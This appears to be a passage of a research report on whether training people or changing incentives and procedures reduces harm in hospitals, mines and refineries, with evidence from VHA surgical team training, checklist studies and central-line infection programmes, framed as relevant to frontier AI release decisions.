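# Training People or Changing Incentives: What Reduced Harm in Hospitals, Mines and Process Plants, and What It Implies for Releasing Frontier AI

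## Two ways to reduce accidents, and how to tell whether they worked

Hospitals, mines, oil refineries and chemical plants all do work that can kill people. They try to make it safer either by selecting and training people better or by changing the conditions those people work under, including what they earn, what their equipment lets them do, and who checks on them. Most safety programmes mix the two, but budgets are limited, so managers still have to decide which measure to fund next. A hospital that wants fewer surgical deaths can send its surgeons on a teamwork course, pay departments for low complication rates, or buy equipment that makes a particular mistake impossible. A mine can retrain its crews or refit its trucks. It makes sense to choose by looking at what happened to deaths and injuries when others tried each option.

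Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, now face a version of this choice. For each new model, they must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. The companies and the governments that oversee them could try to improve the knowledge and character of the people who decide, change what those people and their firms stand to gain or lose, or strengthen procedures and outside checks. AI developers have no long accident record, so this report looks at hospitals, mines and refineries, which have decades of accident data. Differences between these fields and AI may limit the comparison.

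### Three kinds of measure

A *person-focused intervention* aims to change what people know, can do or care about, through training, coaching or selection. One example is a course that teaches ward nurses to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An *incentive-focused intervention* changes what people or firms gain or lose by being safe, through bonuses, fines, promotion rules, public disclosure or legal liability. A company might, for example, give a cash bonus to a crew that finishes the quarter without an injury. A *structure-focused intervention* changes the equipment, procedures, staffing, authority or oversight around the work, as when a factory fits a guard that stops the blade if a hand comes near.

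In practice, the approaches can be hard to separate. Suppose a hospital closes its operating theatres for a day to teach surgical teams to speak up about problems, and from the next morning requires every team to hold a briefing before the first incision. The teaching is person-focused and the briefing is a new procedure. If deaths fall, that alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

Incentives add a further complication because they often work through the other kinds of measure. A fine on a mining company affects safety only through the company's response, which may be better roof supports, a training course, or a legal challenge. A study that compares fines with training is therefore comparing an incentive with one possible response to it.

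### Blaming people and fixing systems

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished a "person approach" to accidents from a "system approach" in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Managers who take the person approach attribute accidents to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of the staff closest to the patient. Those who take the system approach expect people to make mistakes even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences against those mistakes failed.

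Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and alert staff each form a slice, with holes that open, close and move. A single hole rarely causes an accident, but one happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are *active failures*, the slips and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from *latent conditions*, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures or poor design. Managers and designers create these conditions, which can lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl, the operators set off the explosion by breaking plant procedures and switching off successive safety systems. Reason argued that acts like these nearly always have earlier causes at higher levels of the organisation.

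He makes two arguments against the person approach. First, the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is present, so disciplining one nurse leaves the next just as likely to make the same mistake. Second, blame discourages people from reporting errors and near misses, and without reports an organisation cannot find the circumstances that cause them. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. That figure doesn't measure how much harm training prevents, and the essay describes no trial of either approach.

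Reason's division also doesn't match the three kinds of measure above. He puts retraining on the person side, together with incentive measures such as disciplinary action and the threat of litigation, and with poster campaigns. Yet the organisations he holds up as models of the system approach, among them nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, train their workforce to recognise errors and recover from them, and continually rehearse failures. He objects to remedies that single out whoever made the last mistake, not to training in general. By the same reasoning, a penalty on a company's board could count as a system measure, since senior managers create many of the latent conditions.

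### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers have a more practical tool for deciding where to spend money, the *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks measures by how well they tend to work. The standard American version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels, strongest first:

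1. Elimination, such as changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution, such as replacing solvent-based printing inks with plant-based ones.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation that keep the hazard away from the worker.
4. Administrative controls, such as training, job rotation, rest breaks and limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators.

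The top three levels rank higher because they work without much human action. If a factory stops buying a solvent, its workers are protected from inhaling it even if they forget their training or don't wear a respirator. Elimination and substitution are simplest and cheapest while engineers are still designing a plant, and hard to introduce into one that is already running. A manager with an old refinery and a modest budget can often use only the lower levels.

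Hospitals have adapted the idea. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) sorts responses to an accident into stronger, intermediate and weaker actions. In its example, a patient slid off a chair while staff were showering him. The stronger action is to use a shower chair with straps, the intermediate one is to identify patients at risk of falling and bring in extra staff, and the weaker one is to retrain the nurses in the showering procedure. The institute regards retraining as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. England's National Health Service has taught the hierarchy to its patient safety specialists, 483 of whom completed the programme, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026).

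Some researchers question whether the hierarchy suits hospitals as well as factories. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, sorted 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four British hospitals into the five levels. Thirty-five were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. The hierarchy would rate most of these as poor choices, but the researchers argued that training ranges from lectures to realistic group simulations, so a single rank for all of it is of little use to a hospital. They added that a measure's success depends on whether it fits the hazard. If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment.

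Liberati and her co-authors did not measure whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm, so their objection is to the logic of the ranking. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's grouping partly meets that objection by placing simulation-based training with refresher sessions in an intermediate group, above ordinary training. The five-level ranking has firmer support for factories and building sites. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that they broadly supported it. However, the five levels have no place for incentives such as fines or liability rules. Liberati and her co-authors had to classify a noticeboard naming each month's best performer as an administrative control, alongside rest breaks and handover meetings.

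### What rewards do to the unmeasured part of a job

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even though workers respond readily to bonuses. Their answer starts with the fact that most jobs have several parts, some of which an employer can measure better than others.

Consider a refinery operator who divides the day between producing fuel and looking after the equipment. In a simple version of their model the operator's pay is

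*pay = fixed wage + a × (measured output) + b × (measured care of equipment)*

where *a* and *b* are the rates the employer sets. Both tasks draw on the same limited attention, so the operator shifts towards whichever pays better for an extra hour. Output is easy to count. Care of equipment is not, because a neglected valve may hold for years. The employer could still set *b* high and pay on a rough score for maintenance, but then luck would decide much of the operator's income, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay to put up with that. So *b* stays low. A high *a* beside a low *b* pulls attention out of maintenance, which means that *a* should be low too. Where nobody can measure maintenance at all, the best contract may be a plain wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other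 task that competes with it for attention.

Their own example is the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covered. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students test answers to improve her own performance rating. She manipulated the measure itself, which is a different failure from neglecting work that isn't measured. Safety bonuses can lead to both failures. A crew with a bonus for low injury counts may work more carefully, may neglect dangers that seldom show up in the count, or may stop reporting injuries.

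The theory offers remedies besides a flat wage. An employer can weaken the rewards for the competing task, for instance by cutting a production bonus instead of adding a safety bonus. It can forbid some activities, a structural measure that serves the same purpose as an incentive. Or it can split the job, so that one person is responsible for output and another for maintenance, each on different terms. All of this assumes that the tasks compete. Where careful maintenance also raises output, a reward for one helps the other, and the warning applies much less. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from settings such as sales forces and franchised shops, so safety data are needed to show how large the effect is in a mine or a hospital.

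### Counting harm

Any test of a safety measure needs a count of harm and something to divide it by. Hospitals commonly report deaths or infections per thousand patients. American companies use the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. A hundred people work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 2 means that roughly two workers in every hundred have such an injury each year. A narrower rate counts only *lost-time injuries*, which keep the worker away for at least one day. To compare two groups or two periods, researchers often divide one rate by the other to get a *rate ratio*. A ratio of 0.75 means the first rate is 25% lower than the second.

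These rates vary a lot by chance when injuries are few. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours. Its rate is 1.0, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. In another example, one firm has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and a second has 24 in 6 million, giving rates of 1.4 and 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but chance could explain the gap. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. A good year at a single hospital or mine after a training course is therefore very little evidence that the course worked.

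A second difficulty is that the count may cover the wrong danger. *Personal safety* is freedom from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, which usually hurt one person at a time. *Process safety* is the prevention of rare releases, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. The two have different causes, so a handrail that prevents falls does nothing about corrosion inside a pipe. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an outside panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined the company's American refineries. It concluded that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, and that falling injury rates had given it false confidence (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Hallowell and colleagues likewise found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths in 17 years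 of records gathered with construction companies.

Another problem is *under-reporting*, harm that occurs but never reaches the figures. The Baker panel thought that BP's systems probably missed incidents and near misses. *Loss-based safety performance indicators*, by Kjellén and Albrechtsen, notes the complaint that the lost-time rate is relatively easy to manipulate. For example, a supervisor can avoid recording a lost-time injury by giving an injured miner a desk job the next morning. A bonus for low injury counts gives people a reason to hide injuries, so it can look more effective than it is, while a course that encourages staff to speak up can bring more injuries to light and so look less effective. Deaths are much harder to hide, so death counts are more trustworthy, but a single site has few deaths.

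### Separating the measure from everything else that changed

Even if harm is counted accurately and falls after a new measure, it might have fallen anyway. The best check is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the measure, but such trials are uncommon in this field. Of the 100 studies that Dyreborg and colleagues analysed, 16 were randomised, 30 compared a treated group with an untreated one before and after, and 54 relied on repeated measurements over time.

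The usual analysis of a before-and-after comparison with a control group is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose deaths fall from 10 to 6 per thousand operations in hospitals that adopt a training programme, and from 9 to 7 in hospitals that do not. Deaths fell by 4 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the programme is a reduction of 2 deaths per thousand operations. This assumes that death rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. If keener hospitals volunteered first and were already improving faster, the estimate is too high.

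An *interrupted time series* does not need a control group, though researchers sometimes add one as a check. They collect many readings before and after a measure takes effect, fit the earlier trend, and test whether it jumps or changes slope at that date. This keeps them from crediting the measure with a decline that was already under way, as they would in a simple before-and-after comparison. The method suits a national law, which applies to everyone at once. But if new equipment arrived or the reporting rules changed in the same month as a new fine, the method cannot separate those effects from the effect of the fine.

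Unusually bad results tend to improve without any intervention, because they are partly due to bad luck, which seldom repeats. This is called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a hundred mines are equally dangerous, each averaging four injuries a year. In a typical year, about 11 of them record seven or more by chance, averaging close to 8. The regulator sends a safety trainer to those 11, but the training has no effect. The next year they average about four again, their true level, and their combined total drops from about 86 injuries to 44. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the useless training appears to have nearly halved injuries. Real mines differ in their underlying risk, so injuries at the worst ones would fall only part of the way back to the average. If the regulator had sent the trainer to a randomly chosen subset of the 11, the rest would have improved just as much, showing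 that the training didn't work.

Regression to the mean often affects safety programmes, because managers and regulators tend to send help, or penalties, to whoever had the worst year. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, observed that evaluators of health programmes for high-risk patients rarely estimate the effect, though it can be large when they do. Medicare, the US federal health insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often after discharge. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Hospital Readmission Performance*, followed 2,823 hospitals from 2016 to 2019. Among hospitals that began with too many readmissions after hip and knee surgery, the excess shrank by 10.4 percentage points, and regression to the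 mean could account for 3.6 of them. Across five conditions, it could explain between 35% and 48% of the improvement.

Hospitals that had started with fewer readmissions than expected got worse over the same years, as one would expect if good luck had improved their earlier results. The two researchers judged that a link with the penalties remained after the correction. But their measure compares each hospital with the national average, so it can show changes in hospitals' relative positions but not whether readmissions fell nationally.

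None of these designs works for disasters, because disasters are too rare. A refinery may run for thirty years without a major explosion whether it is managed well or badly, so there is no trend to change and no useful rate to compare. Engineers can track warning signs such as leaks and overdue inspections, but the link between those signs and explosions is also hard to test. Much of our knowledge of process safety therefore comes from investigations of single accidents. Investigators already know that the plant exploded, and they seldom visit plants that were run just as carelessly but had no explosion.

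## Team training for surgeons in US veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) began training its surgical teams nationwide in 2006. Deaths after surgery then fell faster in the hospitals that took part than in those still waiting for the training. The evaluation is stronger than most studies of safety training because it had a comparison group and counted deaths. But the programme also required teams to change how they ran each operation, and that change may explain as much of the fall in deaths as the training does.

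### From the classroom to the operating room

The programme lasted more than a year at each hospital. For the first two months, staff from the VHA's National Center for Patient Safety held planning calls with the hospital's leaders and helped them choose a team to lead the change. The hospital then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend a course together. A surgeon and a nurse taught it, using lectures, videos and group exercises. The course drew on crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to share information and to question a captain who may be making a mistake. Surgical staff learned to challenge one another over safety risks, to step back and reassess a situation, and to hand patients over clearly.

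After the course, every hospital had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, using a checklist for both. In the briefing, the team reviewed key facts about the patient and the equipment it would need. In the debriefing, the team discussed what had gone well and what to fix before the next case. Hospitals could write their own checklists, and most made separate ones for each specialty.

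Neily, Mills and colleagues explained in *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (2011) that the programme's designers feared staff would attend the course and return to "business as usual" the next day. To prevent this, the centre interviewed each hospital's team by telephone four times over the following year to discuss obstacles and plan next steps. Hospitals therefore knew that someone outside expected them to change. The course was person-focused, while the compulsory meetings and the follow-up were structure-focused.

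### Fewer deaths in the trained hospitals

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined the programme with 34 that had not yet joined. The data came from a VHA register that samples major operations other than heart surgery and records whether each patient died from any cause within 30 days. The sample covered 182,409 operations over three years.

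Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals between the year before they enrolled and the year they enrolled, and by 7% in the untrained ones. The register's death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were and how complex their surgery was, fell from 17 to 14 per thousand operations in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the untrained ones. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 2 fewer deaths per thousand operations. An average trained hospital had about 850 operations in the sample each year and roughly 14 deaths, so the programme would have prevented fewer than two deaths a year there, too few for the hospital to notice in its own figures.

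Each additional three months a hospital spent in the programme was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per thousand, which would be 2 fewer over a full year, the same as the simple subtraction. The evaluators also scored how fully each hospital had adopted the meetings, from 0 for none to 3 for every case in every specialty. Each one-point increase was associated with 0.6 fewer deaths per thousand. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) reports that complications fell as well, but it covers the same programme and uses the same data, so it shares any bias in the comparison.

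### How much of the fall belongs to the programme

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the others and finished with a similar one. Some of their relative improvement could be regression to the mean. The training team could not see the death rates when it set the schedule, so the VHA did not choose hospitals for their bad results. But a group can start high by chance even without such selection.

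To correct for the gap, the evaluators estimated each hospital's likelihood of being in the trained group, known as a propensity score, from its size, location, complexity and earlier results. They sorted the hospitals into four bands by this score and compared trained with untrained hospitals within each band. Before this correction, the percentage fall in the trained group was about two and a half times the fall in the untrained group. Afterwards it was about one and a half times as large, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 1.10 to 2.07. If deaths in the untrained hospitals fell by 1 per thousand, a fall one and a half times as large would be 1.5 per thousand, and the programme's own contribution would be closer to 0.5 per thousand than to 2.

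The uncorrected comparison is also weaker evidence than it appears. The 18% fall in the trained hospitals was statistically significant and the 7% fall in the untrained hospitals was not, but this doesn't show that the two falls differ. Dividing the first rate ratio by the second (0.82 by 0.93) gives 0.88, or 12% fewer deaths than if the trained hospitals had followed the untrained hospitals' trend. A rough confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.75 to 1.04, which includes no effect.

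The order of training could also have biased the results. A few volunteer hospitals went first, and then the directors of the VHA's regional networks ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were. A hospital that was ready early may already have been improving. It would also have spent more quarters in the programme, so a link between time enrolled and deaths could appear even if the training did nothing. For the 32 of the 74 trained hospitals that joined in 2008, the evaluators measured the change from 2007 to 2008. They measured the untrained hospitals only from 2006 to 2007. Their statistical model adjusts for the general trend, but it has no 2008 data from untrained hospitals to show what would have happened without the training.

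Neily and colleagues worked for the VHA, and several worked for the centre that ran the programme. This is a bigger concern for the briefing scores, which came from the hospitals' own reports, than for the deaths, which other staff recorded without knowing what the study was testing.

Even if the programme did save lives, the study cannot show which part of it was responsible. The researchers suspected that the briefings were essential, because they gave teams a last chance to correct problems before the operation. Teams described learning in a briefing that a patient was taking blood thinners, or still needed clearance from a heart specialist. After debriefings, they repaired broken instruments and ordered spare sets. Requiring everyone to stop and go through a list could catch some of these problems even if nobody had taken the course. But the course may be why a nurse speaks up when the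 list reveals something wrong. A commentary from the Society of Hospital Medicine compared the initial training to a vaccination that wears off without boosters. It warned that people who had only heard about the study might expect one day of teamwork training to produce the same results.

### Checklists without required team training

Studies of surgical checklists offer some evidence on the procedure by itself. The World Health Organization developed a 19-item list that prompts a surgical team to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals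 knew they were being studied, which can itself make people more careful. Even so, thousands of hospitals adopted the list.

Ontario provided a much larger test. Its health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Surgery tends to become safer over time anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison should have overstated the checklist's benefit.

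The Ontario result rules out a halving of deaths like that in the WHO pilot, but not a modest benefit. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The 12% relative reduction in the uncorrected VHA figures falls within that range. Ontario's operations were also less dangerous on average because the study included day surgery and eye operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

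Defenders of checklists replied that Ontario's hospitals had not really used them, although the hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* described the doubts about those figures held by Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the study. Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor use of the list might explain their result, and noted that the province had not required formal team training. They cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. There, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole list, and did not fall among the rest. They thought selection probably explained much of that gap, as it would if teams skipped the list in emergencies, when patients are most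 likely to die.

The argument that staff used the checklist poorly has limits. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or other special effort when they introduced it. A ministry deciding whether to mandate a checklist also needs to know what happens under ordinary levels of compliance, which the Ontario study measured. Researchers also cannot easily check whether failures come from poor use. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% even partly described how teams completed the list. In those studies, the checklist was more clearly linked to communication and safety culture than to complications or deaths.

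Michigan's Keystone Surgery programme, which followed the state's better-known effort against infections in intensive care, was closer to the VHA's approach because it combined checklists with work on surgical teams' safety culture. *A Checklist-Based Intervention to Improve Surgical Outcomes in Michigan* (Reames, Krell and colleagues, 2015) compared participating hospitals with others in the state and found no improvement in infections, complications or deaths. Adding a cultural programme to a checklist therefore does not reliably reproduce the VHA result.

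### Team training where checklists already existed

A French trial tested the training more directly in 31 hospitals that had already introduced checklists (Duclos, Peix and colleagues, 2016, *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training*). The researchers randomly assigned 16 hospitals to receive training based on crew resource management and on using the checklist well, while the other 15 carried on as before. They measured deaths and other major complications within 30 days of surgery.

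The share of patients with a major complication fell from 8.8% to 5.5% in the trained hospitals and from 7.9% to 5.4% in the untrained ones. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the training with cutting harm by more than a third. The ratio between the two changes was 0.90, slightly in favour of training, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.21. These data are consistent with a benefit of the size that the VHA study suggests, but also with no benefit.

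The French trial is less vulnerable than the VHA study to bias from keen hospitals choosing to train. But the French hospitals already used a checklist, which the VHA introduced alongside its course, so the trial estimated only what the course adds to a checklist. That effect was too small to detect among 22,779 patients. Both results could be right if most of the VHA's gain came from briefings that its hospitals had not held before.

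Reviews of team training also provide stronger evidence of better staff behavior than of less harm to patients. *Non-technical skills training in the operating theatre* (2019), a meta-analysis of nine studies, found better teamwork scores after training but no significant change in complications (pooled odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.73 to 1.14). *Interventions to Improve Nontechnical Skills in Surgery* (Ey, Treloar and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 65 studies and found that coaching, workshops and practice with feedback all improved surgeons' communication, leadership and similar skills, but it did not test whether fewer patients came to harm.

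*Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes* (Norton, Janda and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why enthusiasm for training has lasted. In 9 of the 11 studies it found that observed teams at work, patients did significantly better when teams had stronger non-technical skills. Of the 10 studies that introduced training, only 3 reported a significant improvement for patients. Norton and colleagues read the evidence as support for team training, but the observational results may partly reflect well-run hospitals, which tend to have both good teams and good results. The weaker results of the training studies suggest that a course often fails to turn a weaker team into a stronger one, or that the studies were too small to detect the benefit. *The impact of improving teamwork on patient outcomes in surgery* (Sun, Marshall and Sykes, 2018) also found mixed results and suggested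 that longer, more robust training might work more reliably.

### Combining training with a new procedure

*Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (Armstrong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of surgical safety measure across 575 studies. Patient outcomes improved in 30% of the results for education, against 69% for checklists and other memory aids and 85% for standardised procedures. This is only rough evidence for changing procedures over training people, because it counts how often studies reported an improvement, not how large the improvement was, and the 85% rests on only 26 results. Simulation training did much better than education as a whole, improving patient outcomes in 6 of 8 results. The paper also put each programme into one category according to its main component, so its figures don't measure the effect of combining training with a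 new procedure.

*Safer delivery of surgical services* (2016) reports five British experiments in which operating-theatre teams received teamwork training, a redesign of their working procedures, or both. Researchers observed 453 operations. Training alone improved teamwork and use of the WHO checklist, but not how well teams carried out the technical work. Redesign alone improved teamwork and technical work, with less effect on checklist use. Teams that received both improved on nearly every measure. However, these measures covered performance in the theatre rather than injuries to patients, and other training programmes have improved teamwork without a matching fall in injuries.

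This evidence favours hospitals buying the VHA's full package over a one-day course. The package includes a routine that staff must follow and a year of outside follow-up, and it may have prevented somewhere between half a death and two deaths per thousand major operations. Nobody has measured how much of that is due to the course. A trial could measure this by giving some hospitals the compulsory briefings alone and others the briefings plus the course. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 13 deaths per thousand, it would need roughly 54,000 operations in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. The French trial enrolled fewer than 27,000 patients in its two groups combined.

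## Central-line infections: a checklist programme, simulation training and a payment rule

Hospitals and governments have used all three kinds of measure against infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a patient's large veins. Michigan's intensive-care units changed how doctors insert the lines. A Chicago teaching hospital made junior doctors practise on a simulator until they passed a test. In 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating the infections. Infection rates were already falling in many hospitals, so it is hard to say how much each measure reduced them.

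### How lines become infected and how hospitals count the infections

A central line, or central venous catheter, is a narrow tube that a doctor threads into a large vein until the tip lies close to the heart. Germs can get onto or into the tube during insertion, or later when staff use it to give drugs or take blood, and then pass straight into the bloodstream. Patients with these infections have 2.75 times the odds of dying, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Increased cost of care and length of stay*. Much of that difference arises because sicker patients need lines for longer. The odds ratio was 1.51 in the studies that matched patients by severity of illness.

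Hospitals calculate the infection rate by dividing the number of infections by the number of *catheter-days*. One patient with a line in place for one day counts as one catheter-day, even if the patient has several lines. A unit with ten such patients every day reaches 1,000 catheter-days in 100 days, and three infections in that time give a rate of 3 per 1,000. If doctors stop using lines in patients who don't need them, infections and catheter-days both fall, so the rate may hardly change even though fewer patients are harmed.

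The count also depends on judgement. *Institutional factors associated with the incidence rates of central line-associated bloodstream infection* gives the American definition, which covers patients who have had a line for more than two days and whose infection did not spread from elsewhere in the body. Someone has to decide whether the germs came from the line or from another source, such as an infected wound. Staff will also miss some infections if they rarely send blood to the laboratory.

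### The Keystone programme in Michigan

In October 2003 Michigan's hospital association and researchers at Johns Hopkins University invited the state's hospitals to join a safety programme called Keystone ICU. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 103 intensive-care units, which held 85% of the state's intensive-care beds.

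The programme asked doctors to do five things that the CDC already recommended: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Most of the effort went into getting staff to do them every time. Each unit put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist during insertion. Staff stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Pronovost and colleagues did not record who stepped in, but the job falls naturally to the bedside nurse, who is usually junior to the doctor. On daily rounds, the team discussed whether each patient still needed the line.

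Some obstacles were outside the doctors' control. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in the line kits for their intensive-care units. The project wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it.

Keystone also trained people. A doctor and a nurse from each unit learned about safety and the five practices through fortnightly conference calls, coaching and state-wide meetings, and then taught their colleagues. Units received their infection counts every month and their rates every quarter, and could compare the rates with anonymous figures from other units. The comparison added a mild incentive to improve, since few doctors want their unit to be the worst in the state.

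The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, the estimated reduction was 66%, with a confidence interval from 50% to 77%. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Infections could still occur in units that reported none, because a unit with 500 catheter-days in a quarter and a true rate of 1.4 would average 0.7 infections per quarter and report zero about half the time by chance.

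The study had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they started the programme immediately. Missing figures probably do not explain the fall in infections, which was larger in the 53 units with continuous data. But no one observed insertions, so the researchers could not tell how often staff followed the five practices. The units were also introducing a general safety-culture programme, a daily goals sheet and measures against pneumonia.

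Later studies with comparison groups give the programme some support. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites one in which deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. It also cites a trial outside Michigan that randomly assigned groups of hospitals to the programme and found that infections fell faster than the general trend in the hospitals that used it.

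### Matching Michigan

England's health service tried to repeat the result with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011. Of the country's 223 intensive-care units, 215 submitted infection data. The units joined in four waves, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting.

In the adult units, the rate fell 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first wave's opening quarter to 1.48 across all waves in the final quarter, close to Michigan's 1.4. But each new wave joined at about the rate the previous wave had already reached. Infections that patients had picked up before entering intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel with those acquired there. The decline did not speed up after staff attended training on the five practices, and units that sent people to both training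 days did no better than the others.

This could mean that the programme added little to a decline that was already under way. The Department of Health had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and many hospitals had already switched to chlorhexidine. Or the waiting units may have copied the programme early, using materials its organisers had put on a public website, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. Either way, a before-and-after study like Keystone's would have shown the whole 60% as the programme's effect.

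Keystone's gains may still have been real despite the English result. Michigan started with twice England's infection rate, and few of its hospitals had chlorhexidine in their kits, so it had more room to improve.

### Why Michigan may have worked

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, rejected the popular idea that a simple checklist explained the programme's success. They gave six reasons for it, most of them concerned with how the units influenced one another. Forty units signed up at first, and others followed until staying out would have looked bad. Calls and residential workshops, some with 500 people, created a community whose members did not want to let each other down.

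The leaders also persuaded staff that these infections were preventable, when many had accepted them as part of intensive care. They told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed how much infection rates varied between units. The other three reasons were tools that changed staff habits in different ways, pressure from regular infection figures, and what the researchers called "hard edges", an occasional threat of sanctions behind a mostly persuasive approach.

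The researchers developed this theory after the programme ended and had not observed it in progress. Two of the five had helped run it. Matching Michigan, the English programme, offered a partial test, because another team led by Dixon-Woods spent about 910 hours watching staff in 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part. Matching Michigan used most of the same tools but had little of the same community, and staff from different units hardly met after two training events.

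According to staff, the programme transformed one unit, helped five build on work they had already begun, and changed little in the other 11. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist during the insertion, and only two units consistently used it that way. Yet Dixon-Woods and colleagues saw most of the recommended practices in nearly every unit, including the two that had not joined. Neither the checklist nor the Michigan-style community was therefore necessary for good practice. English hospitals had adopted these practices through other means, including years of government pressure that many staff resented.

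The unit that changed most had found that its infection rate was much higher than staff believed. One of its consultants (senior doctors) arranged for an experienced nurse to watch each insertion and encouraged her to interrupt. The nurses watched the consultants too, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. In another unit, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant would not allow any other way. More teaching about hygiene would not have helped that doctor, who already knew the correct method but lacked the authority to use it.

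### Practising on a simulator

Other doctors may want to follow the correct method but lack the skill. Many learned to insert lines under the old rule of "see one, do one, teach one". In *simulation-based mastery learning*, trainees take a test on a realistic model and practise with feedback. They must reach a minimum score before an instructor certifies them. The course takes a few hours.

Traditional training left large gaps in skill. Jeffrey Barsuk, a physician at Northwestern University in Chicago, and his colleagues tested graduates' ability to insert dialysis catheters, which also go into a large vein. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* reports that only 17% passed. In a separate group of 17 trainees, none passed, although most had already inserted such catheters in patients.

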